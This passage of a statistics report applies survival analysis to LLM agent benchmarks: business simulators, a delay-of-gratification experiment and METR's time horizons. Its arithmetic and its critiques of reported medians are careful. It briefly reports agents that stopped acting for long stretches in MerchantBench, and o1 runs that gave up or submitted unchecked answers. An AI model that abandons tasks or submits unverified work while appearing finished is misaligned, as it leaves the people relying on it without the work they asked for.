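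Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% survival rate can't come from five runs. The published averages and standard deviations fit two runs, one that survived and one that failed around month 61 (own calculation). The headline survival rate of 16% also seems to leave this model out, since 8 of the 50 runs by the other ten models survived. The average row of the results table gives 26%, but it includes the human experts, who always survived, as if they were another model.

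Han and colleagues emphasize that the small Qwen3.5-9B did much better than the far larger Qwen3.5-397B. Four of the smaller model's five runs survived, compared with one of the larger model's five. This difference could easily be due to chance, since Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.21 (own calculation).

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) later used the same simulator in *Procedural Graphs*, with 50 runs per setting, and plotted full Kaplan–Meier curves. They were testing a method that gives the agent step-by-step advice from a graph of procedures. They reported the share of runs that reached each of the simulated economy's crises, in months 32, 59 and 112. These shares show roughly where the median survival time lies.

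| Model | Advice | Month 32 | Month 59 | Month 112 | Month 132 | Average length | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 100% | 78% | 52% | 44% | 89.8 | 112–132 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 100% | 80% | 60% | 58% | 98.6 | above 132 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | no | 100% | 38% | 8% | 6% | 50.3 | 32–59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 100% | 54% | 46% | 34% | 79.2 | 59–112 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | no | 100% | 42% | 28% | 26% | 63.8 | 32–59 |
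| Grok 4.1 Fast | yes | 100% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 75.1 | 32–59 |

(The medians are our own readings of the shares.)

Without advice, Gemini 3.1 Pro survived 3 of 50 runs (6%), far below the 50% that Han and colleagues reported from two runs. The two studies may have set up the agent differently. But even with a true survival rate of 6%, the model would survive at least one of two runs 12% of the time (own calculation), so the results don't necessarily conflict.

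Claude Sonnet 4.6 without advice has an average run length of about 90 months, although more than half of its runs were still going at month 112. The average is lower than the median because some runs failed early and the surviving runs count for at most 132 months each.

Even with 50 runs per setting, some of the gains from the advice are uncertain. The improvement in full survival is clear for Gemini 3.1 Pro (p = 0.0008), but not for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (p = 0.23) or Grok 4.1 Fast (p = 0.20). We calculated these p-values with Fisher's exact test, which ignores when the runs failed. A log-rank test on the individual failure months might detect smaller differences.

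The same data are enough to reject a constant hazard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 without advice had 28 failures in 4,490 months of exposure, which gives a half-life of 111 months if the hazard is constant. About 9 of the 50 runs should then have failed by month 32, but none did. The chance of that is about 1 in 20,000 (own calculation). The runs probably all survived that long because the company starts with enough cash to last for a while whatever the agent does. A half-life would therefore be a poor summary of this test, however many runs it had.

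Tests also score failed runs differently, which affects how readers should interpret their averages. Han and colleagues give a bankrupt run a score of zero. Lu and colleagues average the company's monthly value over the months before it failed, so Gemini 3.5 Flash has an average score of $28.59 million even though all its runs without advice went bankrupt.

### Why 24 outcomes are not 24 independent runs

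CEO Arena has by far the most results per model of the four tests in their original form. Of 216 company outcomes, 16 were bankruptcies. Doubao Seed 1.8 went bankrupt in 9 of 24 outcomes, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 3 each, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 1. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen 3.8 Max, Gemini 3.8 Flash and a fixed set of rules called Rule CEO never went bankrupt.

However, these outcomes come from only three random seeds, which determine the simulated economy's shocks. For each seed, *CEO Arena* has one market with all eight language models and eight more in which Rule CEO replaces one of them. Each model therefore appears in eight markets per seed, and any two of those markets share six of the model's seven rivals (own count). If one seed's shocks hurt a certain strategy, they probably hurt it in all eight markets.

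The *design effect* measures how much information this overlap costs. Suppose each outcome has variance σ² and any two outcomes from the same seed have correlation ρ (rho). The sum of m such outcomes has m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

σ²/m × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If the outcomes were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. The design effect is the extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of outcomes by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. With eight outcomes per seed and an assumed correlation of 0.3,

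design effect = 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1,

effective sample size = 24 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 8.

| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Effective number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 5.2 | 5 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 3 |

(Own calculations.)

If a model has no bankruptcies in 24 independent runs, its bankruptcy rate is below 12% with 95% confidence. With about 8 effective runs, that limit rises to 32%, and the standard error of Doubao Seed 1.8's 37.5% bankruptcy rate grows from 10 percentage points to 17 (own calculations).

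The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. An analyst could estimate it by comparing how much results vary between seeds with how much they vary within each seed, but three seeds provide little information about variation between seeds. Each seed has only eight outcomes for Doubao Seed 1.8, so its nine bankruptcies must have occurred under at least two seeds. This rules out the extreme case in which one unfavorable economy caused all nine.

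Shared seeds can help when comparing two agents. If both face the same shocks, subtracting one result from the other cancels part of the shared variation. CEO Arena compares each model with Rule CEO this way, in the same company under the same seed.

### Repeated runs in one fixed world

CEO Arena also includes two more runs of all nine markets under one of the seeds. The nine agents' final scores, averaged over the three runs, gave the same ranking as the main results, but some agents swapped places in individual runs. Qwen 3.8 Max made an average profit in some runs and an average loss in others. The economy's random shocks were the same each time, so these differences came from variation in the agents' choices and their rivals' responses.

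As with the shared seed in CEO-Bench, repetition in a fixed world shows how consistently an agent performs in that world, not how it would do in a different one. Suppose results vary between worlds with variance B, and between repeated runs in the same world with variance W. With m runs in each of K worlds, the variance of the overall average is

B/K + W/(K × m).

More runs per world shrink only the second term, so with one world B stays at its full size however many runs the tester makes. If B is 30% of the total variance, five runs in one world give an estimate only as precise as about 2.3 runs in separate worlds would, and even unlimited runs in that world would match only about 3.3 (own calculation).

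E-Commerce Bench is close to this case. Fixed rules determine what customers buy and which prices suppliers accept, and the fraudulent suppliers, about a quarter of the total, follow the same rules in every run. Only the wording of the suppliers' messages varies. Yet four models went bankrupt in only some of their runs. Chance therefore still enters through the agent's own choices, and perhaps through its reactions to differently worded messages, although Fan and colleagues argue from the fixed rules that any difference in outcome is due to the agent's policy.

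A fixed world lets testers compare models on equal terms and reproduce results, but a model may do well because its habits suit this particular year of promotions and disasters. In EnterpriseArena, random noise differs from run to run, but every run has the same economic history. The 50 runs by Lu and colleagues show how often an agent survives those three crises, not how it would cope with crises at other times. Running each agent once in each of many worlds would test that better than running it many times in one.

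### Reaching the last day without doing the job

Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *MerchantBench*, ran a simulated online store 48 times, for 365 simulated days each. They tested eight models in two agent programs, ReAct and Hermes, with three runs of each combination. The store closes if penalties use up its security deposit, but no store closed in any run. If closure is the failure event, all 48 runs are therefore censored at day 365.

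Many of the agents did very little for part of the year, however. They had a chance to act every 12 simulated hours, or 60 times in 30 days. For each agent, Shi and colleagues calculated the share of these chances it used in its least active 30-day period. With ReAct, Kimi K2.6 averaged 10.6%, or about 6 out of 60, and Qwen3.7-Max averaged 11.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 99.4%, and the human participants averaged 100%. According to a post introducing *MerchantBench* on the AI platform Hugging Face, agents "may gradually stop acting" in long runs.

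An analyst could instead count a run as failed once the agent uses less than a quarter of its chances over 30 days. By that rule, at least 7 of the 48 runs failed (own calculation from the three-run averages). The published averages don't show when the quiet periods occurred, so an analyst would need the full records to calculate survival times.

An agent that has a quiet month may become active again later, and its business isn't necessarily failing, because products already listed in the store can keep selling. Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes used only 22.2% of its chances in its quietest periods, yet it finished with the highest average net assets of any model. Inactivity is a sensible failure event for testing whether an agent keeps working, but a store owner who cares about profit would need a different one.

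## The claim-or-defer experiment: survival curves from 84,540 short runs

Analysts can afford thousands of runs of a task much shorter than a business simulation, and with thousands of failures they can see how the hazard changes over time. Igor Bogdanov, Olga Manakina and Chung-Horng Lung ran such a task 84,540 times for *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*. They based it on the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which a child could eat one treat now or wait and get two.

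Each run has up to 20 steps, which the prompts describe as minutes. At every step the agent must answer "I eat the marshmallow" or "I wait". Eating earns one point and ends the run, while waiting through all 20 steps earns two. The failure event is eating the marshmallow, which Bogdanov and colleagues call claiming the reward. If the agent never claims the reward, they treat the run as censored at step 20.

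The experiment covered eight models under 64 conditions each. An agent either saw what other agents had done or played in isolation, and it either had to use a tool for questioning itself or could choose to. The prompt could also assign it an age (child, adult or senior) and an attitude to sweets (craving, liking or neutral), or omit either or both. The 512 combinations of model and condition averaged 165 runs each.

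According to Bogdanov and colleagues, 17.6% of runs claimed the reward, including 6.2% at the very first step.

### When agents claim

About 6% of runs claimed at the first step, compared with the roughly 1% expected if the hazard were constant (own calculation: 1 − 0.8245^(1/20), where 0.8245 is the share that never claimed). Over the other 19 steps, the hazard averaged about 0.7% (own calculation). A test with five runs would probably have missed the early spike, since there is a 73% chance that none of the five would claim at the first step.

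Bogdanov and colleagues describe three patterns:

| Pattern | Hazard | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Near-flat | low throughout, with occasional late spikes | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku |
| Early spike | concentrated in the first two or three steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Two peaks | high at the start, rising again from step 14 | Llama 3.1 8B, Devstral Small |

Some models are hard to classify. Bogdanov and colleagues put Qwen3-235B in the near-flat group in one table and in the early-spike group in an appendix. They list DeepSeek 3.1 both as an early-spike model and in a separate "context-sensitive" group. GPT-4o mini has only 15 claims in the analysis of agents' reasons, which covers 98% of all claims. That is fewer than one per step, so its hazard is clearly low, but there are too few claims to tell whether it is flat.

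The agents' stated reasons for claiming also changed over the run. In steps 0 to 5, they cited impulse or craving in 42.6% of claims. In steps 14 to 19, they weighed costs against benefits in 42.4% of claims and mentioned fatigue in 19.7%. Bogdanov and colleagues don't think the models were tired, and suggest that the models reproduce how people write about self-control or that the task makes fatigue a more natural excuse later on.

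The hazard in the pooled data could fall because the runs differ, as Zhao argued for easy and hard tasks, even if no agent becomes safer by waiting. Suppose 12% of runs have a 50% chance of claiming at each step and the other 88% have a 0.33% chance. Then 6.3% of all runs claim at the first step and 82.4% never claim, almost exactly the published figures. The overall hazard drops from 6.3% at the first step to 0.3% by the tenth because the runs most likely to claim have already ended, although no individual run's hazard changes (own calculation). Looking at each condition separately would help, but each combination of model and condition has only about 27 claims on average, spread over 20 steps.

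### The discrete-time hazard model

Bogdanov and colleagues used a *discrete-time hazard model* to estimate how each condition affects the hazard, which here is the probability that an agent claims at a given step if it hasn't already. Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022) explain the method for medical data in *Survival prediction models*.

The analyst first makes one row for each step of each run. Each row contains the step number, the run's conditions, and a 1 if the agent claimed at that step or a 0 if it waited. If the agent claims at the third step, the run has three rows, marked 0, 0 and 1. If the agent never claims, the run has 20 rows, all marked 0.

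If h₁, h₂ and so on are the hazards at each step, these two runs contribute the following factors to the likelihood:

- Claims at the third step: (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × h₃
- Never claims: (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h₂₀)

A censored run therefore needs no special treatment. Each row contributes one factor, either h or 1 − h, and multiplying the factors gives the same likelihood as a *logistic regression*, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. As Suresh and colleagues point out, the rows within a run don't have to be independent. The factors multiply because each hazard is conditional on the run having survived the earlier steps.

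If the regression includes only the step number, it gives the same hazard estimates as the Kaplan–Meier method. The full model adds the conditions:

ln(h / (1 − h)) = αₜ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The left side is the logarithm of the *odds*, the chance of claiming divided by the chance of waiting. Each step has its own αₜ, so the hazard can follow any pattern over the run. Each x is 1 if a condition applies and 0 if it doesn't. The *odds ratio*, e^β, is the factor by which the condition multiplies the odds of claiming at every step.

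Splitting runs into rows doesn't create more evidence. In a medical example, *Discrete-Time Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Mortality Prediction* (2026) split the records of 299 patients into 1,215 rows, which still contained 96 deaths. Splitting the 84,540 runs gives about 1.5 million rows (own calculation), which still contain 14,025 claims.

### Odds ratios and what pooling hides

The child persona had the largest effect, with an odds ratio of 8.65 compared with the adult persona. If the adult persona's hazard is 0.5% at each step, the child persona's is about 4.2%. Over 20 steps, 9.5% of adult personas and 57% of child personas would claim (own calculation).

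*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) reports the same experiment with only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in 19,200 runs. These runs are probably part of the 84,540, since both papers report 15 invalid runs.

| Comparison | Odds ratio, all eight models | Odds ratio, Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|
| Child persona vs adult | 8.65 | 66.3 |
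| Senior persona vs adult | 5.60 | 7.55 |
| Likes sweets vs craves them | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Neutral about sweets vs craves them | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Must question itself vs may | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| Isolated vs sees other agents | 0.99 | 0.78 |

Pooling the models hides large differences between them. Gemini was less likely to claim in isolation, but across all eight models isolation made no clear difference (p = 0.51). If the Gemini runs are indeed the same, the other seven models claimed slightly more often in isolation, 17.0% of the time compared with 16.2% when they could see other agents (own calculation from the published averages), which roughly cancels Gemini's decrease.

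The regression also assumes that a condition multiplies the odds by the same factor at every step. Suresh and colleagues note that this prevents the hazards of two groups from crossing. Bogdanov and colleagues included model family as a condition, so their regression gives all eight models the same pattern over time, only higher or lower. This conflicts with their finding that some models have an early spike and others a late rise. An analyst could fit each model separately or let the effects vary by step.

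### A median that the curve never reaches

In the claim-or-defer experiment, S(t) never falls below about 0.82. The median survival time is the point where S(t) reaches 0.5, so this experiment has no median. Yet Bogdanov and colleagues give a median of 16.98 steps, which they describe at one point as the median among the runs that failed.

It can't be the median among failed runs, because most claims came much earlier. About 35% came at the first step (own calculation: 6.16 ÷ 17.55). The rate at which agents contradicted themselves, by arguing for both waiting and claiming, is also evidence that most claims came early. This happened in 0.8% of claims in steps 0 to 5, 2.1% in the middle of the run and 2.8% in steps 14 to 19. The overall rate was 1.25%, which is only possible if roughly 60–80% of claims came in steps 0 to 5 (own calculation, allowing for rounding). The median among claims was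 therefore step 5 or earlier.

The restricted mean has a different problem. Bogdanov and colleagues give its limit as step 20 and report 16.47. But if 82.45% of runs last all 20 steps, those runs alone contribute

0.8245 × 20 = 16.49,

so the restricted mean can't be lower than that, even if every other run claimed immediately. The gap is larger for agents that could see others, where the lowest possible value is 16.54 and the published figure is 16.48 (own calculations).

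A limit of 19 fits better, because the steps are numbered 0 to 19 and Bogdanov and colleagues' program records a run that never claims as ending at step 19. Those runs contribute 15.67 steps to the restricted mean, which leaves about 0.81 for the runs that claimed, or an average of 4.6 steps each. This is consistent with most claims coming early. Counting the final decision to wait would raise the restricted mean to about 17.3 (own calculations).

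The table shows how the published median compares with four possible definitions.

| Definition | Expected value | Consistent with 16.98? |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan–Meier median | not reached | no |
| Median among claims | 5 or less | no |
| Median of all runs, with unclaimed runs entered as 19 | 19 | no |
| Average of 512 separate medians, with unclaimed runs entered as 19 | depends on the conditions | yes |

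(Own calculations.)

The last definition makes the median, the restricted mean and the early claims agree, and none of the usual ones does. Bogdanov and colleagues don't say they used it, but two details suggest they did. Their figure of 16.9785 equals 8,693 ÷ 512 to four decimal places, and a random number with four decimals would match a fraction of 512 only about one time in 20. They also head a related table "means across cells", where a cell is one combination of model and condition.

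The Gemini results support the same conclusion. Manakina and colleagues report a median of 14.8, but 12.5% of runs claimed at the first step and only 24.1% claimed at all. More than half of the claims therefore came at the first step, so 14.8 can't be the median among claims. They also report medians of 15.22 for isolated agents and 14.41 for those that saw others, and of 15.03 for the optional tool and 14.59 for the required one. Each of these groups covers 32 conditions, and all four medians match a whole number divided by 32, with the whole numbers in each pair adding up to 948 (own calculation). The reported medians are therefore very likely averages of medians.

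An average of medians is easy to misread as a typical survival time. If the median were 19 in 90% of conditions and 0 in the other 10%, the average would be 17.1, even if no run had ended near step 17. Averaging across conditions may also explain why the claim rate is given as 17.6%, although 14,025 claims in 84,540 runs is 16.6%. Such an average gives each condition equal weight, whatever its number of runs.

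When a survival curve stays above one half, an analyst can write "median not reached" and give the share still surviving at the limit. *Long-Term Disability Outcomes in Relapsing–Remitting Multiple Sclerosis Patients* reports restricted means in such cases. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) note in *Survival Analysis Part I* that other percentiles can also be read from the curve. Here, the time by which 10% of runs had claimed would probably fall within the first six steps.

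Extrapolating to a median would make little sense for this task, because an agent that waits through step 20 receives the larger reward and has nothing left to claim. A constant hazard would put the median at about 72 steps, and a continuation of the lower hazard after the first step would put it at about 93 (own calculations). Treating the agent's run as censored is fine for estimating the curve up to step 20, but the agent has finished its task, unlike a company still trading on day 500.

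### What more runs don't fix

With this many runs, sampling error in the overall claim rate is tiny if the runs are independent. But runs in which agents saw each other's choices were not independent. In the Gemini experiment, six agents played together, and one agent's early claim could influence the other five. Clark and colleagues note that the Kaplan–Meier method assumes events occur independently. If outcomes within a group of six had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 2.5, and 1,000 runs would be as informative as 400 independent ones (own calculation).

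Manakina and colleagues used standard errors that allow for such groups, but Bogdanov and colleagues don't mention a similar adjustment when they describe their regression. Another option is a multilevel model. *Geographic remoteness, area-level socioeconomic disadvantage and inequalities in colorectal cancer survival* uses one to separate variation between patients from variation between the areas where they live.

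The claim rate also depends heavily on which conditions Bogdanov and colleagues chose. When they left out both the age and the attitude to sweets, almost every agent waited to the end. With fewer child personas, the overall rate would have been lower. It is also debatable whether an agent told to act like a child who craves sweets has failed when it eats the marshmallow. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between personas may reflect goals implied by the prompt.

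Running the same 64 conditions more often wouldn't show how agents respond to other wordings, rewards or tasks. The models are also small, old or both. Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B all date from 2024. An agent that only has to repeat "I wait" has no suppliers to pay or customers to keep, so we can learn little from its survival curve about how long a newer model could run a business.

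## METR's time horizons: half-lives from tasks of fixed length

The best-known measure of how long AI agents can work is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent completes in half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, gives agents tasks of known length and records whether each run succeeds, but not when a failed run goes wrong. The claim-or-defer experiment, by contrast, recorded the step at which each agent claimed its reward.

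### How METR estimates a horizon

Version 1.1 of METR's test has 228 tasks, most of them in software. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about 8 hours. No task takes longer than 30 hours.

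METR pays skilled engineers to attempt the tasks and sets each task's length to the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no valid human time, so METR uses an expert's estimate for them.

Each agent then makes about eight runs at every task, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. How long the agent takes doesn't matter. METR fits this curve to the results:

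P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the formula gives one half) and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic regression on the logarithm of task length, and METR picks the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Some tasks come in families of close variants, so METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n. To get the 95% interval, it resamples the families, tasks and runs many times and refits the curve each time.

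### The horizon as a half-life

Ord's constant-hazard model gives a simpler curve. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, and

P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. An agent that passes 70% of one-hour tasks should pass 49% of two-hour tasks. The formula also gives the half-life from a single task length. If a share s of runs succeed at length t,

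h = t × ln 2 / (−ln s),

so 70% at one hour means a half-life of about 1.9 hours (own calculation).

Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and an agent that fails any one of them fails the whole task. If he is right, the 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds four times in five, should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first edition of METR's results, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise in the data. He judged that his curve fitted about as well as METR's overall, with one parameter instead of two.

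### What pass-or-fail results reveal

In survival analysis, an agent that completes a task of length t has a failure time beyond t, so the run is right-censored. If the agent fails, its failure time is before t, and the run is *left-censored*. The tester never observes the exact failure time. Statisticians call this *current status data*, because the tester learns each case's status at only one moment. A doctor who tests each patient once for an infection has the same kind of data.

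With a constant hazard λ, a success contributes exp(−λt) to the likelihood, as any right-censored run does. A failure contributes 1 − exp(−λt), the probability of failing at some point before t.

The loss from not knowing the failure times is smaller than it may seem. Statisticians measure it with *Fisher information*. In a large sample, the variance of an estimate is about one divided by the total information, so a run with information 0.5 is worth half as much as a run with information 1. For the logarithm of the mean failure time θ, with u = t/θ, the information per run is:

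- 1 for an observed failure time
- 1 − exp(−u) for a run that the tester watches until it fails or reaches t
- u² / (exp(u) − 1) for pass or fail on a task of length t

At one half-life, u is ln 2, and the three values are 1, 0.50 and 0.48. The table gives the last two for other lengths.

| Task length (half-lives) | Chance of success | Information, watched run | Information, pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|
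| 0.1 | 93% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 2.3 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.05 |

(Own calculations.)

On short tasks, knowing exactly when a run failed would add almost nothing, because the failure time could only fall within a narrow range. On very long tasks nearly every run fails, so learning that a run failed reveals almost nothing about the half-life, though learning when it failed would reveal a lot. A pass-or-fail test is most informative when the task is 2.3 half-lives long, a length at which the agent succeeds a fifth of the time.

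### Different tasks are not points along one run

These calculations treat a four-hour task as the first half of an eight-hour task. But METR's four-hour and eight-hour tasks involve different problems, and the eight-hour ones may be harder or easier per minute. Nguyen and Fithian define the success curve as an average over all tasks of a given length, so it need not match the survival curve of a run on any one task.

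There is good evidence that agents mostly either can or can't do a given task, and that chance during the run decides fewer outcomes than a half-life would suggest. If failures came at random during a run, repeated runs at the same task would often disagree. On a task exactly as long as the half-life, eight independent runs would all succeed or all fail only 0.8% of the time (own calculation: 2 × 0.5⁸). Agreement is more likely on tasks that are far easier or harder for a given agent, as many are. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that METR's curve, with independent runs, would give unanimous results for about 60% of pairs of agent and task, but the actual share is 83%.

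Task length is also a poor guide to difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of 26 models, and found that it hardly changes over that range. An agent with a half-life of 15 minutes should pass 91% of two-minute tasks and 25% of 30-minute tasks (own calculation), but tasks of nearly equal difficulty should have similar pass rates. When Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve, the horizons of several models in the 2-to-15-minute range moved outside METR's published 95% intervals. They also conclude that raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

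Ord acknowledges part of this problem in a footnote. Like Zhao, he notes that when tasks are mixed, each could still have a half-life that the combined curve hides. Testing that would require failure times within runs of the same long task. The records exist, and Kwa and colleagues read 63 failed runs to classify what went wrong. In half of the 32 failures by OpenAI's o1, the agent gave up or submitted an answer without checking it. Determining when such failures occurred is possible but takes judgment, because an agent may recover from an earlier mistake.

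In a post on the limits of the method, METR (2026) warns against reading a horizon as how long an AI can work on its own, since agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do. A five-hour horizon therefore can't be compared with 500 simulated days in CEO-Bench.

### How wide the intervals are

When METR introduced version 1.1 in January 2026, METR (2026) gave these estimates for two leading models of the time:

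| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

Each upper limit is more than four times its lower limit. If failure times were observed and the hazard were constant, nine failures would give an interval about as wide as GPT-5's (own calculation, chi-square method). METR made roughly 1,800 runs per model, eight per task. Most of them add little, because many tasks are far too easy to help locate the horizon and repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same result.

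The two intervals overlap from 170 to 480 minutes. Both models attempted the same tasks, so an unusually hard set would lower both estimates. METR says comparisons between models are therefore somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, but it still sees little point in asking whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another.

The choice of tasks matters more than the number of runs. The previous version of METR's task suite had 170 tasks, 14 of them at least 8 hours long, and version 1.1 has 31 that long. The change raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's by only 11%, but lowered the upper limit of its interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

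These figures also predate a March 2026 correction, when METR (2026) removed a penalty in the fitting program that had made every curve slightly too flat. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

### An agent that passes nearly everything

As agents improve, they fail fewer of METR's tasks. If an agent succeeded at every task, the best estimate of its half-life would be infinite, as it is for a model with no bankruptcies in CEO-Bench. METR's logistic curve would have the same problem, because increasing h would always improve the fit. The data would then support only a lower bound.

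That bound depends on what the analyst assumes. Suppose an agent passes 20 separate eight-hour tasks with one run at each. Under a constant hazard, the exposure adds up to 160 hours, and the half-life is above 37 hours with 95% confidence. Without that assumption, the results show only that the agent would pass at least 86% of similar eight-hour tasks, with the same confidence. Its horizon is then longer than eight hours, but the data don't show how much longer (own calculations). The 37-hour bound treats 20 eight-hour tasks as evidence about a 37-hour task, which the objection about different tasks rules out.

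A few failures are enough for METR's fit to give a finite horizon, but that estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed the model's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though its record was now strictly better. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, and there were no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain its far end.

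Other reasonable choices have effects of similar size. Fitting a different curve can lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by up to 35%. Leaving out METR's public tasks lowers it by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning research tasks. METR says it has no sign of cheating and sees the drop as an example of how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

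In May 2026, METR reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper limit is nearly twice the length of the longest task. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, and in June it gave three different figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new results, warns that METR may skip some releases, so a missing estimate doesn't mean that a model did badly.

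METR released a further round of measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Longer tasks should turn some lower bounds into estimates, but tasks that no agent passes give only an upper bound. In one new task the models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

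Nguyen and Fithian caution that, for longer tasks, difficulty may not keep rising with length as it does in the present suite. If it levels off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a modest improvement in the models could raise horizons sharply.

### Estimates beyond the observed range

The assumed curve also matters for tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data and found a shape parameter below 1 for every model, which means the hazard falls as a task goes on. This persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord puts the typical shape parameter at about 0.6.

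METR's own curve usually implies a falling hazard as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% and 80% horizons of 59 and 15 minutes correspond to a slope β of about 1 (own calculation). The chance of success on a task of length t is then h/(h + t), where h is the 50% horizon. The hazard is 1/(h + t), which halves between the start of a task and h. The next table compares the three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours.

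| Task length | Constant hazard | METR's curve, slope 1 | Weibull, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 94% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 64 hours | below 0.01% | 6% | 3% |
| *99% horizon* | *3.5 minutes* | *2.4 minutes* | *12 seconds* |

(Own calculations.)

Dropping the assumption of a constant hazard triples the predicted chance of success on a 16-hour task, and the other two curves give similar predictions. At 64 hours, longer than any task in METR's suite, those two predictions differ by a factor of two. Their 99% horizons, which matter to anyone who needs a reliable agent, differ by a factor of 12. Ord gives a factor of 20.

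The data don't settle which curve is right. Hamilton compared METR's curve with the Weibull for 14 language models, and each curve fitted better for seven. Ord leans slightly toward the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he considers 99% horizons very uncertain. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no scoring errors, but its whole suite has 228 tasks.

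### Failed human attempts

Censoring also affects the task lengths, because many of the people METR hired didn't finish. Kwa and colleagues calculated the lengths of the longer tasks from 286 successful attempts and left out the rest. They give the total number of attempts as 558 in one place and about 460 in another, so they excluded between 38% and 49%.

Leaving out the people who give up is the same shortcut as dropping an agent's censored runs. Suppose four people attempt a task. Two finish, after 2 and 4 hours, and two give up, after 3 and 6 hours. METR's method gives a task length of 2.8 hours, the geometric mean of 2 and 4. Treating the other two attempts as right-censored gives about 4.9 hours. This second figure is this report's own calculation, which assumes that the logarithms of the times are normally distributed with the standard deviation of 0.78 that METR measured.

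Dropping failed attempts therefore makes tasks look shorter than they are, which biases the horizon downward. If every task were twice as long as recorded, every horizon would double. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge the bias and expect it to be largest for long tasks, where people often succeed less than half the time. They say it may lead them to underestimate how fast models are improving.

METR had reasons for leaving the failures out. Some people lacked the right expertise, and others may have been bored or interrupted. The pay scheme also rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up to move on to a task where they expected to earn more. People have the most reason to quit when they see that a task will take them a long time, so the censoring is probably informative. If so, a standard survival analysis would still make the tasks look too short. But if people gave up because they didn't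 know the field, counting their attempts would make the task look longer than it is for a qualified person.

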